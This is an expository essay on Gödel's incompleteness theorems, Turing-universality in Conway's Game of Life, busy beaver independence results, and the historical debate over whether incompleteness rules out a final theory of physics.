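Gödel's theorem applies to the Game of Life only because patterns of live cells can carry out any computation. Cellular automata had this ability from the start. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build a copy of itself, and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested studying the question on a grid of cells. Von Neumann devised a rule with 29 states per cell and began designing a pattern with a construction arm, a control unit and a long tape of instructions. He died in 1957 before finishing the design, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966.

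Von Neumann's self-copying machine uses its tape twice. It first follows the tape as instructions for building a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. This avoids an infinite regress in which the tape would have to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on. The diagonal lemma relies on a similar double use, since it puts a formula's own number into the formula. Von Neumann's automaton was also Turing-universal, meaning it could carry out any computation given a suitable starting state.

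Conway wanted a much simpler rule whose patterns were still hard to predict. In Gardner's 1970 column he conjectured that no finite pattern in Life could grow without limit, and offered fifty dollars for a proof or a counterexample. Bill Gosper and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the prize within weeks by finding a pattern that produces an endless stream of smaller ones.

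### How Life computes

The smaller patterns are gliders. A glider has five live cells, and every four generations it reappears in the same shape one cell further along a diagonal. Gosper's pattern, the glider gun, releases a new glider every 30 generations. A stream of gliders can carry a signal if we divide it into equal time slots and read a glider as 1 and a gap as 0.

Glider collisions can be used to build logic gates. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing both vanish. Suppose a gun's unbroken stream of gliders crosses an input stream A. Each glider in A removes one of the gun's gliders, and each gap in A lets one through, so after the crossing the gun's stream carries "not A". If this stream then crosses a second input stream B, a glider in B survives only where it meets a gap, which happens only where A had a glider. After the second crossing, B's stream carries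 "A and B".

| A | B | The gun's glider | B's stream after both crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| glider | glider | vanishes at A | glider |
| glider | gap | vanishes at A | gap |
| gap | glider | passes A, vanishes at B | gap |
| gap | gap | passes both | gap |

In the last case a stray glider keeps moving, but a small stable pattern called an eater can absorb it and then recover its shape. Since "not" and "and" are enough to build every other logical operation, gliders and guns can reproduce any circuit.

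A computer also needs unlimited memory. Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy solved this problem in *Winning Ways for your Mathematical Plays* (1982) by storing a number as the distance between a two-by-two block and the rest of the machine. One fleet of gliders pushes the block further away and another pulls it closer. The distance has no upper limit, so one block can store any whole number. Marvin Minsky had already shown that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation if it can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. The computer's starting pattern is finite, although it may spread for ever.

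*Winning Ways* gave a design but no finished pattern. In 2000 Paul Rendell built a Turing machine in Life with three states and three symbols, which takes 11,040 generations per step. He later built a universal machine that constructs more tape as it runs. In 2013 Dave Greene completed a Life pattern that makes a full copy of itself, including its instructions, as von Neumann's automaton was meant to do.

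### Sorting questions by their form

Some questions about Life are easy even though it is universal. Influence travels at most one cell per generation, so whether a given cell is live at generation *t* depends only on a square of (2*t* + 1)² cells in the starting pattern. For generation 10, that is 441 cells. Even Robinson arithmetic can reproduce this finite calculation as a proof.

"This pattern eventually dies out" and "this pattern eventually returns to an earlier state" are existential statements, so each has a proof whenever it is true. "This pattern never dies out" is a universal statement, which can be true without having a proof in a given system.

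"This pattern grows without bound" is more complicated. It means that for every number *s* there is a generation with more than *s* live cells. Reaching 50,000 live cells does not prove the statement, because the growth may stop, and staying below 100 does not disprove it, because the growth may start later. The statement can still be easy to prove for particular patterns. The glider gun returns to its original form every 30 generations after releasing another glider, so the whole pattern gains five live cells each time.

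| Question about a finite starting pattern | What the answer "yes" means | If the answer is yes, is there always a proof? | If the answer is no, is there always a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this cell live at generation *t*? | the result of a finite calculation | yes | yes |
| Does the pattern ever die out? | there is a generation at which … | yes | no |
| Does the pattern survive for ever? | at every generation … | no | yes |
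| Does the pattern grow without bound? | for every size there is a generation at which … | no | no |

Questions of the last form are harder in an exact sense. A device that correctly answered every question of the form "does this program halt?" could also answer every question about whether a pattern dies out. But no program could use the device to answer every question of the form "does this cell light up infinitely often?", which has the same logical form as the question about growth. The proof applies Turing's argument to programs that can use the device.

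Independence is also less informative about growth than about survival. If a pattern's survival is independent of a consistent system containing Robinson arithmetic, the pattern must survive forever. But a statement that a pattern grows without bound can be independent whether it is true or false. If it is false, the population never exceeds some ceiling, which is a universal statement that the system may be unable to prove.

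### A pattern that searches for a contradiction

In three steps, we can turn a program that searches for a contradiction among the proofs of ZFC, the standard set theory, into a Life pattern whose fate cannot be proved in ZFC.

1. Write the program for ZFC, so that it stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 there.
2. Translate the program into a Turing machine, and the Turing machine into a finite Life pattern.
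3. Mark an empty cell well away from the machinery, and arrange for the pattern to fire a glider through it if the program stops. Nothing else ever reaches the marked cell.

If ZFC is consistent, the program never finds the proof it is searching for, and the marked cell stays dark at every generation. For each generation, ZFC can prove that the cell is dark, because this takes only a finite calculation. ZFC can also prove that the pattern works as designed, so that the cell stays dark for ever if and only if ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC could prove that the cell never lights up, it could also prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

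If ZFC is consistent, the marked cell never lights up, but consistency alone doesn't rule out a ZFC proof that it does. A consistent system can prove false existential statements, as does the system for Life with the false axiom "this pattern eventually dies out". So we must also assume that ZFC is sound, at least for existential statements. Then "the marked cell never lights up" is independent of ZFC.

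None of this affects how the pattern runs, because applying the rule doesn't require knowing whether ZFC is consistent. An observer who checks the cell at any chosen time will find it in the state calculated from the starting pattern.

If we strengthen ZFC by adding an axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set, we can prove that ZFC is consistent and therefore that the marked cell stays dark.

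### How small the machine can be

The Turing machine in the second step can be surprisingly small. The usual measure is the number of states in a machine that uses only two symbols and starts on a blank tape. Such a machine has two instructions per state, one for each symbol it might read. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, announced in 2016 that Adam Yedidia, then a student, had built a machine with 7,918 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, under reasonable assumptions about consistency. Their paper brought the number down to 7,910. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records, of which these are the main ones:

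| States | Date | Who found the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919, then 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
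| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 2016 machine of Yedidia and Aaronson looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that the logician Harvey Friedman devised. Friedman has not published a proof that the statement is independent of ZFC. O'Rear's machines and their successors instead search through proofs for a contradiction. The last three machines in the table also come with computer-checked proofs.

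Part of the saving comes from searching a simpler theory than ZFC. As Ligocki and House explain, the machines of O'Rear, Riebel and Wade search a theory that omits two of the axioms, regularity and choice. Regularity forbids, among other things, a set that is a member of itself. Leaving it out does no harm, because if somebody derived a contradiction using regularity, we could rewrite every line to be only about sets built up in stages from the empty set. All the axioms, including regularity, can be proved for those sets without assuming regularity, so the rewritten derivation would produce a contradiction in the simpler theory too. A similar translation works for the axiom of choice. A machine that searches the simpler theory therefore halts exactly if ZFC is inconsistent. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the theory behind the 230-state machine appears to need just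 one axiom schema, a single pattern that generates infinitely many axioms.

A smaller machine breaks the record only if it tests a theory at least as strong. In November 2026 theHigherGeometer passed on news of a 192-state machine that halts exactly if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations is much weaker than ZFC, which can prove it consistent, so ZFC can prove that the 192-state machine never halts.

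The figure of 215 is only an upper limit, and ZFC might be unable to settle whether a much smaller machine halts. Researchers also approach the question through the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. As Quanta Magazine (2025) describes it, players list every Turing machine with *n* rules (one for each state), discard those that never halt, and find the one that runs longest before halting. BB(*n*) is the number of steps that machine takes. Anyone who knows BB(*n*) can determine whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. BB(215) is a definite whole number, but if ZFC could prove its value, it could also prove that Reshetnikov's machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC itself is consistent.

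The value for five states, BB(5), is known to be 47,176,870. In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this, but an online collaboration did so in 2024. According to *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), the first stage of the computer-checked proof detected simple loops and ran the shorter computations to their end. It decided 175,373,810 machines, of which 126,994,099 never halt. The remaining machines needed more elaborate arguments, and a few needed individual proofs. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that in July 2026 Marcelo Fornet and others used the AI model Claude to translate the proof into a second proof-checking language, Lean. The last parts they translated were the individual proofs for two machines, Skelet #1 and Skelet #17.

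BB(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, evaluated from right to left, where 10↑↑*k* is a tower of *k* tens, each the exponent of the one below. One obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, to get 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This seems very unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens. Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, wondered whether ZFC might be unable to determine the busy beaver numbers from as early as seven, eight or nine states.

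The number of states does not measure how hard it is to determine whether a machine halts. Along with the machine for set theory, Yedidia built a 4,888-state machine that halts if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and a 5,372-state machine that does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the larger machine never halts. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

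### Finite worlds

The search through ZFC needs unlimited room. A closed grid of *n* cells, such as a rectangle whose opposite edges join up, has only 2ⁿ possible states, so every history on it eventually enters a repeating cycle.

Every question about such a grid can then be settled in principle. A cell lights up infinitely often exactly if it is live somewhere in the cycle, and no pattern grows without bound. Finding the cycle does not even require a record of every past state. One can run two copies of the grid, one twice as fast as the other, and wait until they agree. (A language that lets us multiply generation numbers would still contain arithmetic, but its independent statements would be about those numbers, not about the grid.)

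If we build the ZFC-searching pattern on a closed grid, its search eventually runs out of room. The marked cell either lights up within 2ⁿ generations or never does, and ZFC can prove whichever is true. If the cell stays dark, that means only that the search found no contradiction in the space available, which no longer implies that ZFC is consistent.

The computation can take an enormous amount of time, though. A ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that ran through a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years, or about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Most patterns on a grid this small repeat far sooner, but larger grids have room for circuits that count through enormous numbers before they repeat. For some cellular automata, a method that always predicted finite grids quickly would also quickly solve every problem that needs only a modest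 amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram's *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut predicts its outcome substantially faster than going through the steps. Many famous successes of physics depend on shortcuts. For example, an astronomer can calculate where a single planet orbiting a star will be in a thousand years without working out its position on every day in between. Wolfram, a physicist, argued that such cases are exceptions and that irreducible processes are common in nature.

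Two cellular automata on a single row of cells differ in how easily we can predict their distant states. In Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. Starting from one live cell, the rows form Pascal's triangle, with live cells for odd numbers and dead cells for even ones. To find the state of a cell at step 1,000,000, we can write the step number and a number for the cell's position in binary, with about twenty digits each, and compare them digit by digit. In Rule 30, a cell is live at the next step if its left neighbour is live now or if at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is live, but not if both conditions hold. This rule is hardly more complicated, but from the same start its central column looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether the *n*th cell of that column can be found with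 substantially less work than running *n* steps.

No method can predict every Life pattern at generation *t* in a time that grows only modestly (as a polynomial) with the size of the pattern and the number of digits in *t*. This follows because Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some computations have no substantially faster equivalent, and Life can carry out those computations with only a modest slowdown. Particular patterns, such as the blinker, can still have shortcuts.

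Irreducibility and independence are different obstacles to prediction. Irreducibility concerns how long it takes to reach an answer that a run would eventually provide, while independence means that a given system has no proof either way. A question about a distant generation on a closed grid may have no quick answer, but it is never independent of ZFC. The marked cell of the ZFC-searching pattern is the reverse case. If ZFC is consistent, a program that always prints "dark" correctly predicts the cell at every generation without simulating the pattern, but ZFC cannot prove that the program is always right.

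### From the halting problem to strong emergence?

Philosophers draw a related distinction between weak and strong emergence. Mark Bedau called a state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's parts only by simulating every step, which is close to Wolfram's irreducibility. A strongly emergent state cannot be deduced from the parts at all. Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025), in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, argue that limits on computation make strong emergence plausible even in a universe that is a computer.

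They assume that the universe is a deterministic Turing machine, or a simulation running on one, that it can carry out only finitely many steps in its lifetime, and that only random information enters it from outside. In such a universe, some programs run for so long that nobody inside could find out by running them whether they halt. The argument then uses *MIP\* = RE*, a 2020 result in quantum computing theory by Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues. *MIP\* = RE* shows that if a program halts, two provers who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate could convince a much weaker verifier that it does. The time the verifier needs does not depend on how long the program runs.

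Murialdo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a blind verifier, Alice, who has two marbles that feel identical. Bob claims that they differ in colour. Alice hides them behind her back, swaps them or not, and asks Bob which is which. If they looked the same, Bob could only guess, and his chance of being right *N* times in a row would be one in 2ᴺ. After enough correct answers, Alice is almost certain that the marbles differ, even though she can't see the difference.

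Suppose a robot takes Alice's place, for a program that halts after an extremely long time. The robot moves one way if the evidence passes the test and another way if it fails. According to Murialdo and colleagues, the robot's hardware and input do not fully determine its behaviour, which also depends on the fact that the program halts. They call this third factor "ethereal information". Since nothing inside the universe could derive this fact step by step, they conclude that the robot's action would be strongly emergent, provided the evidence can arise within the universe. In that case, they say, either strong emergence exists or the universe is not the kind of computer they assumed.

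The difficulty is that the robot only has to check some messages, which is quick, and never has to work out whether the program halts. Its next state depends on its present state, the messages and some random coin tosses. A pocket calculator that displays "prime" when someone enters 97 receives only the keystrokes, not the primality of 97 as an extra input. In the same way, the fact that the program halts explains why convincing messages are possible, but it does not act on the robot separately from them.

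Murialdo and colleagues try to isolate the third factor by imagining two universes that are alike in every respect that can be derived from within, but the program halts in the first and not in the second. They suppose that identical messages pass the test in the first universe and fail it in the second. But with the same messages and coin tosses, the robot performs the same calculation and must get the same result. In a note, they grant that two physically identical universes would have the same answer and that the answer is probably "logically entailed". They describe the pair as two hypothetical possibilities for one universe. But at most one of those possibilities is coherent, because arithmetic determines whether a given program halts.

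Their definition of strong emergence is also weaker than the traditional one. They count a state as strongly emergent if no finite computer inside the universe could predict it, even when the state follows logically from earlier states and the rules. A closed Life grid could also have such states, because it may have room for only a small computer and a history too long for that computer to work out in advance. Yet the grid reaches each of those states by applying its rule once more, so a world can lack the resources to predict its distant future and still have enough to take its next step.

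In the thought experiment, the convincing messages come from aliens outside the universe, which the assumption of a closed universe forbids. Murialdo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove such evidence could arise inside the universe, but they argue by analogy that it is plausible. A photon moves at the speed of light from the moment it exists, without ever accelerating to it, and a machine might likewise come into existence already able to answer halting questions. But they also assume that the rule and the random input produce everything that happens in the universe, which would have to include this machine and its answers.

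The theorem about provers makes the problem worse, because it implies that no fixed amount of entanglement lets provers demonstrate halting for every program that halts. If some amount were enough, an ordinary computer could search all the strategies available to provers with that much entanglement and decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. So in a universe of limited size, some programs halt but no provers inside it could ever hold enough entangled particles to demonstrate that they do.

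## The dispute from the 1950s to 2008 over a final theory of physics

The search for a short list of axioms for physics is older than Gödel's theorem. *Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert 1902), the text of a 1900 lecture, listed 23 problems for the new century, the sixth of which was the "mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics". Hilbert attempted part of this in 1915 in "The Foundations of Physics", which derived equations for gravity and electromagnetism together from a few axioms. Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, says the attempt failed mainly because it left out the nuclear forces and quantum theory. Hilbert remained optimistic, declaring in a 1930 radio address that mathematics has no unanswerable questions and that, in his opinion, natural science has none either. Gödel's theorem appeared in print a few months later.

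Work on Hilbert's sixth problem continues one piece at a time. The encyclopedia article *Hilbert's sixth problem* lists a 2025 paper in which Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derive the equations of fluid flow from Boltzmann's theory of colliding particles. A theory of everything would complete this work, and physicists and logicians have argued since the 1960s about whether Gödel's theorem rules out such a theory.

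### Gödel on the laws of a computing machine

Gödel published almost nothing about incompleteness and physics. Barrow's *Gödel and Physics* repeats a story that the physicist John Wheeler asked Gödel how his theorem was connected with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and that Gödel got angry and threw him out of the office. But in drafts from the 1950s that he never published, Gödel discussed what mathematics adds to the laws of nature. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that mathematics consists of conventions about language and has no content of its own.

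Stöltzner, in *Gödel and the Theory of Everything*, quotes the main passage. Gödel's example is the electronic tube, which early computers used as a switch. The laws for a single tube are very simple. An engineer who connects many tubes also wants to know how the whole system will react, and Gödel argued that the laws for single tubes do not contain these general laws. He gave three reasons:

- The general laws may use concepts that the simple laws lack, such as a combination of any finite number of elements.
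- To understand the simple laws, it is enough to know how to apply their mathematical concepts in each particular case. Rules for particular cases do not imply the general laws that govern them.
- If the mathematical problem is unsolvable, the general law may require "new empirical inductions". We would then have to accept it because observations support it.

For the last of these, Gödel pointed out that Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, implies a law about how a computing machine behaves. Suppose a machine takes the even numbers in turn, looks for two primes that add up to each one, and stops if it ever fails. If the conjecture is true, the machine never stops. Someone who understands every tube in the machine can work out what it will do at any step. But if the conjecture were independent of their axioms, they could not derive the law that the machine never stops. They could still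 come to believe it as people believe laws of nature, because it has held in every case so far.

Goldbach's conjecture may not be independent of any axioms we would want to use. Feferman (2006), in *The nature and significance of Gödel’s incompleteness theorems*, noted that nobody had yet shown any famous open problem of this kind to be independent even of Peano arithmetic. The Life pattern that searches ZFC for a contradiction is a safer example. If ZFC is sound, it is a law about that pattern that the marked cell never lights up, but ZFC cannot prove it.

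Gödel added that we might need general mathematical laws even to predict a single observation, if that observation depends on infinitely many physical elements. This cannot happen in Life, where a cell's state at any generation depends on only finitely many cells at the start, but it could happen in a theory with continuous space. Gödel did not infer from any of this that the laws of physics are endless. Stöltzner thinks Gödel probably even believed in a theory of everything, though one with many levels and no single master equation.

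### Jaki and the theory nobody could know to be final

Stanley Jaki was a Benedictine priest who, according to the Vatican Observatory, held doctorates in both theology and physics. He used Gödel's theorem against the idea of a final theory in *The Relevance of Physics* (1966) and in several later books. Jaki, in *A Late Awakening to Gödel in Physics*, complains that more than a hundred periodicals reviewed the 1966 book and not one reviewer mentioned the three pages on Gödel. (He also remembered coming across the same argument in a book from the early 1960s, but had forgotten its title.)

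Jaki relied on the second incompleteness theorem. He argued that an advanced physical theory includes arithmetic, so it cannot prove its own consistency and therefore cannot show that it is necessarily true, even in its mathematical part. He wanted to leave room for a God who freely chose to create this universe, so he opposed any theory meant to show that the universe could not have been otherwise. The physicist Steven Weinberg hoped for something close to such a theory in *Dreams of a Final Theory*, where he described the final theory as so rigid that any slight change would produce logical absurdities.

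In October 1976 Jaki sat on a conference panel with the particle physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann told an audience of two thousand that he would have a final theory of fundamental particles within three months, or certainly within three years. Jaki replied that even then Gell-Mann could never be sure it was final, because of Gödel's theorem. "Whose theorem?" Gell-Mann asked. By Jaki's account, Gell-Mann was telling people in Chicago a few weeks later that Gödel's theorem made it impossible to formulate a final theory. Jaki disagreed with this too, because he thought physicists could formulate such a theory but could not know rigorously that it was final.

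This is a reasonable conclusion, but Gödel's theorem contributes little to it. Formal systems for Life and for a variant in which a birth requires four live neighbours can both be consistent. We therefore couldn't learn from a proof of consistency which rule a world follows, let alone that it had to follow that rule. The theorem also doesn't rule out part of Weinberg's hope, because showing that a rival theory contradicts itself takes only a finite derivation. Jaki himself grants that, quite apart from Gödel, no theory can guarantee that nobody will discover something new. So we couldn't know that a theory was final even if it were too simple for Gödel's theorem to apply.

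### Dyson's inexhaustible physics

The physicist Freeman Dyson used the first incompleteness theorem to argue that physics is inexhaustible, a conclusion he welcomed. In the 1980s he had only said he hoped physics would prove as inexhaustible as mathematics, and that he would be disappointed if a finite set of equations could describe all of physical reality. By 2001 he had an argument for it. The World Economic Forum in Davos invited Dyson and the string theorist Brian Greene to debate the question "When will we know it all?" before business and political leaders. To make the event more amusing, the organizers asked Greene to defend "Soon" and Dyson to defend "Never".

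Dyson set out his side in a May 2004 review of Greene's book *The Fabric of the Cosmos* in The New York Review of Books. He argued that Gödel's theorem applies to physics because the laws of physics are finite in number and include the rules of mathematics. He concluded that our knowledge will always be incomplete, even "within the domain of the basic equations of physics".

"Inexhaustible" could mean that there are always more laws to find, or that there is always more to learn about what the known laws imply. Dyson's premises support only the second claim, and they include the assumption that the set of laws is finite. Yet he used the argument against Greene's position, which Dyson remembered as the view that physicists will be "done" once they have the fundamental equations.

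Greene wrote to the magazine that he held no such view. He had said in Davos that the search for the basic constituents and deepest laws might one day end, and he had written in an earlier book that finding them would be a beginning for science. So Greene and Dyson did not disagree if "inexhaustible" refers to the consequences of the laws.

### Hawking's change of mind

Stephen Hawking, who had been one of the best-known optimists, suggested in his 1979 inaugural lecture at Cambridge that physicists might have a complete, consistent and unified theory by the end of the century. *Godel and the End of Physics* (Hawking, 2002), a lecture for the centenary of the physicist Paul Dirac, explains why he no longer expected one. His doubts began with M-theory, a candidate for a unified theory that consists of several overlapping theories. Each works well only under certain conditions, and nobody had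 found a single formulation that works under all of them. Hawking wondered whether a finite number of statements could capture the theory of the universe at all, a question that reminded him of Gödel.

Hawking called the laws of nature "complete" if they let us, at least in principle, predict the future to arbitrary accuracy from the state of the universe at one time. In quantum theory this means predicting the wave function, which gives the probabilities of what we will observe. Logicians mean something different by "complete". The lecture then connects Gödel's theorem with prediction in two ways.

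Hawking reasoned that if a physical theory is a mathematical model, then unprovable mathematical results correspond to physical problems whose answers nobody can predict. He turned Goldbach's conjecture into a question about wood blocks. Can we always divide an even number of blocks into two piles, neither of which we can arrange in a rectangle? A single row does not count as a rectangle, so each pile must contain a prime number of blocks. Ten blocks, for example, divide into piles of three and seven.

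Hawking immediately set this example aside. A finite number of trials settles the question for any specific number of blocks, so this was not the kind of unpredictability he had in mind. The conjecture is about all even numbers, while any experiment with blocks involves only one at a time. Feferman reports that the logician Torkel Franzén also explained why the blocks are irrelevant to the completeness of physics.

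**Models inside the universe.** Hawking put more weight on the fact that physicists are part of what they describe. His reasoning went as follows.

1. Physicists usually treat a theory as if it existed outside the universe, where a model could contain any amount of information at no cost.
2. In fact we and our models are both part of the universe. A physical theory therefore refers to itself, as in Gödel's proof, and we might expect it to be either inconsistent or incomplete.
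3. A model has to store its information in an arrangement of particles. Confining a particle to a small region takes energy, and energy is equivalent to mass. Too much information in one place would therefore collapse into a black hole.
4. Existing versions of M-theory define the wave function at every point of space, which would require an infinite density of information. But if the wave function is not defined at every point, we cannot predict the future to arbitrary accuracy.
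5. Someone may find a version of M-theory that respects the limit on information. Past experience and "the analogy of Godel's theorem" suggest that it will be incomplete too.

The comparison in step 2 is the weak point, because storing a theory inside the world it describes does not produce the formula about provability that Gödel's proof requires. Von Neumann's self-copying machine carries a full description of itself and runs without paradox. A pattern in Life could also store Conway's rule in a small block of cells, which would obey the rule like any other cells. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* goes further than Hawking and concludes that any theory claiming to be universal must be incomplete, but it depends on the same comparison.

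A limit on information rules out a fully detailed model of the universe's present state inside the universe. The obstacle is a lack of room for the model, which has little to do with proof. Theorems about observers inside the systems they measure describe this obstacle more exactly. On a closed Life grid of 100 cells, a memory of 50 cells cannot distinguish all 2¹⁰⁰ states of the grid, yet we can settle every question about whether and when each cell lights up. The black-hole limit may even count against Gödel-style incompleteness, because if the whole universe can hold only a finite amount of information, it may resemble a closed grid more than an endless one.

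### The replies to Dyson

Dyson's review prompted a discussion among logicians on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Don Fallis, who started it, noticed a tension in the review. Dyson had suggested that gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, are physically meaningless if no experiment can detect them, yet he based a claim about physics on mathematical statements that no experiment seems able to test.

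The logician Martin Davis thought that Dyson had confused a theory with our ability to work out its consequences. He illustrated this with Newton's theory of gravity and the motion of three bodies. Independence is a worse obstacle than a difficult calculation, but Davis added that a stronger logic would decide each independent statement without changing the laws of physics. Such a logic could, for example, refer to sets of objects and sets of those sets.

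McCarthy's physicists in the Game of Life are a counterexample to Dyson's inference. Their laws are a finite set of rules and Gödel's theorem applies to their mathematics, yet they have all of their fundamental physics once they guess Conway's rule. They cannot be certain that the rule has no exceptions, but the same is true of the laws in any science.

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, published in July 2004, Feferman replied that the undecided statements belong to higher arithmetic, so the physical laws could still be complete. He also doubted that the issue matters in practice. ZFC is enough to formalize all the mathematics physicists use, and he saw no evidence that they will ever need anything stronger. He had already conjectured that all scientifically applicable mathematics fits into a system that proves no more about whole numbers than Peano arithmetic does.

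Feferman pointed Dyson to another kind of inexhaustibility. Any such system has infinitely many theorems, and people have proved only finitely many at any given time. Most progress comes from using accepted principles ingeniously and requires no new ones.

Dyson conceded, apologizing to Greene for misrepresenting his views and thanking Feferman for explaining "why we do not need Gödel's theorem" to be convinced that science is inexhaustible. He kept that conclusion but no longer defended the argument from Gödel.

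### Are the undecided statements only about numbers?

In *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005), Franzén made nearly the same reply as Feferman. He wrote that the incompleteness theorem does not prevent us from producing "a complete theory of stars, ghosts and cats", as long as nothing we say about them can be interpreted as a statement about natural numbers. In a review of the book, Zach agreed that Dyson and Hawking had reached their conclusions too quickly, but thought Franzén had also dismissed them too quickly. Someone still has to specify what counts as a physical statement, which statements a physical theory should prove, and what it means for such a theory to be complete.

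Franzén's condition is demanding. Statements about Life patterns can be interpreted as statements about numbers, and so can statements about any machine with unlimited memory and time. In Gödel's own example, "This machine never stops" is equivalent to a statement of arithmetic, but it is also a prediction about tubes and wires. We therefore cannot always classify undecided statements as mathematical and exclude them from the physical ones.

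Feferman's conclusion holds even without that separation. If the law for tubes determines what every tube does at every moment, the unproved statement is about the machine's whole future and does not reveal any gap in the law.

### What physicists want from a theory

Members of the mailing list discussed the subject again in 2008, in the exchange where Chow gave his example of the world-destroying bomb. Brian Hart, whose question had started the exchange, also received several answers about what physicists want from a theory of everything.

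Vladik Kreinovich answered that physicists want to predict particular events. They are very happy if Newton's theory gives every planet's position at any time. They do not worry if it fails to settle whether, for every moment *t*, there is a later moment *s* at which the Moon is exactly 250,000 km from the Earth's position at *t*.

This is the difference in Life between asking whether a cell is live at generation 10 and asking whether it is live infinitely often. But Kreinovich somewhat understates what physicists want, because they care a great deal about conservation of energy, which is a statement about every moment. They can prove it in many theories, and Gödel's theorem does not invalidate those proofs, but it does imply that some other general statements have no proof.

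Tero Tulenheimo thought that the theorem should alarm anyone who wants an algorithm that lists all truths about the universe. Physicists might instead want a categorical theory, one that fits a single structure. The online notebook *Gödel's Theorem* quotes a similar view from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who held that Gödel's result does not directly affect "descriptive completeness", the most important kind of completeness. The drawback of a categorical theory is that the logic it needs has no mechanical rules that yield all the consequences. The theory would also have to include more than laws. Conway's rule, for example, fits a different history for every starting pattern, so a description that fits only one history must also specify the starting pattern.

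Alasdair Urquhart suggested that a theory could be complete in its physical implications even if its mathematical foundations were incomplete. He admitted that "complete in its physical implications" is unclear, but guessed that physicists would be very happy with a theory that covers gravity and predicts all the basic properties of the elementary particles. By Hawking's count, the Standard Model, the current theory of those particles, contains 24 numbers that physicists must choose to fit their measurements. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a better theory from predicting all 24.

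### Kiefer and the continuum

Kiefer, a physicist at the University of Cologne, revived the case against a knowable final theory with an argument about space-time. General relativity, string theory and most other candidates treat space and time as continuous, with as many points as there are real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the size of that infinity, is independent of ZFC. Kiefer concludes that we can never decide whether a given theory is final unless space-time is discrete and the universe has finitely many degrees of freedom (independent ways its state can vary). In 2026 he told Wolchover that a final theory should have no undecidable statements, and so should not involve a continuum.

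Removing the continuum would not be enough to avoid Gödel's theorem. Life has no continuum, since its cells are separate and we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, yet the theorem applies to systems that describe its patterns. Tarski's theory of the real numbers does describe a continuum, and it is complete. The condition in Kiefer's essay that the world be finite matters much more, because every question about the history of a closed Life grid can be settled.

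The same confusion affects one of Kiefer's examples, the problem of telling whether a material has an energy gap above its lowest energy state. In his essay, Kiefer traces its undecidability to the halting problem and the assumption of an infinitely large system, but in Wolchover's column he attributes it to continuous space.

The continuum hypothesis is also unlikely to be an obstacle to prediction. Adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC gives no new theorems about whole numbers, so neither can help settle whether a program halts or what result a calculation will give. Fallis observed in 2004 that it is hard to see how a physicist would test statements about such large and complicated sets of real numbers. He expected mathematicians to settle them on purely mathematical grounds. A final theory is one with no deeper principles behind it, and the independence of the continuum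 hypothesis does not show whether such principles exist. Kiefer grants that only observation can ultimately decide between continuous and discrete space.

### Laws and outcomes

Barrow, a cosmologist at Cambridge, distinguishes the laws of nature from their outcomes. He expects the laws to be few, simple and highly symmetrical, while the outcomes are complicated and usually lack the symmetry of the laws. The law of gravity, for example, is the same in every direction, but a planet is always in some particular direction from its star. Barrow sees no reason why incompleteness should hamper the search for the laws, which is a search for a pattern, but he expects it to limit what we can work out about some of the outcomes.

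He also points out that physicists and logicians work in opposite directions. Logicians choose axioms and work out what follows from them, while physicists observe some of what follows and try to find the axioms. Gödel's theorem is about what can be proved from given axioms, so it doesn't directly limit anyone's chances of guessing the right ones.

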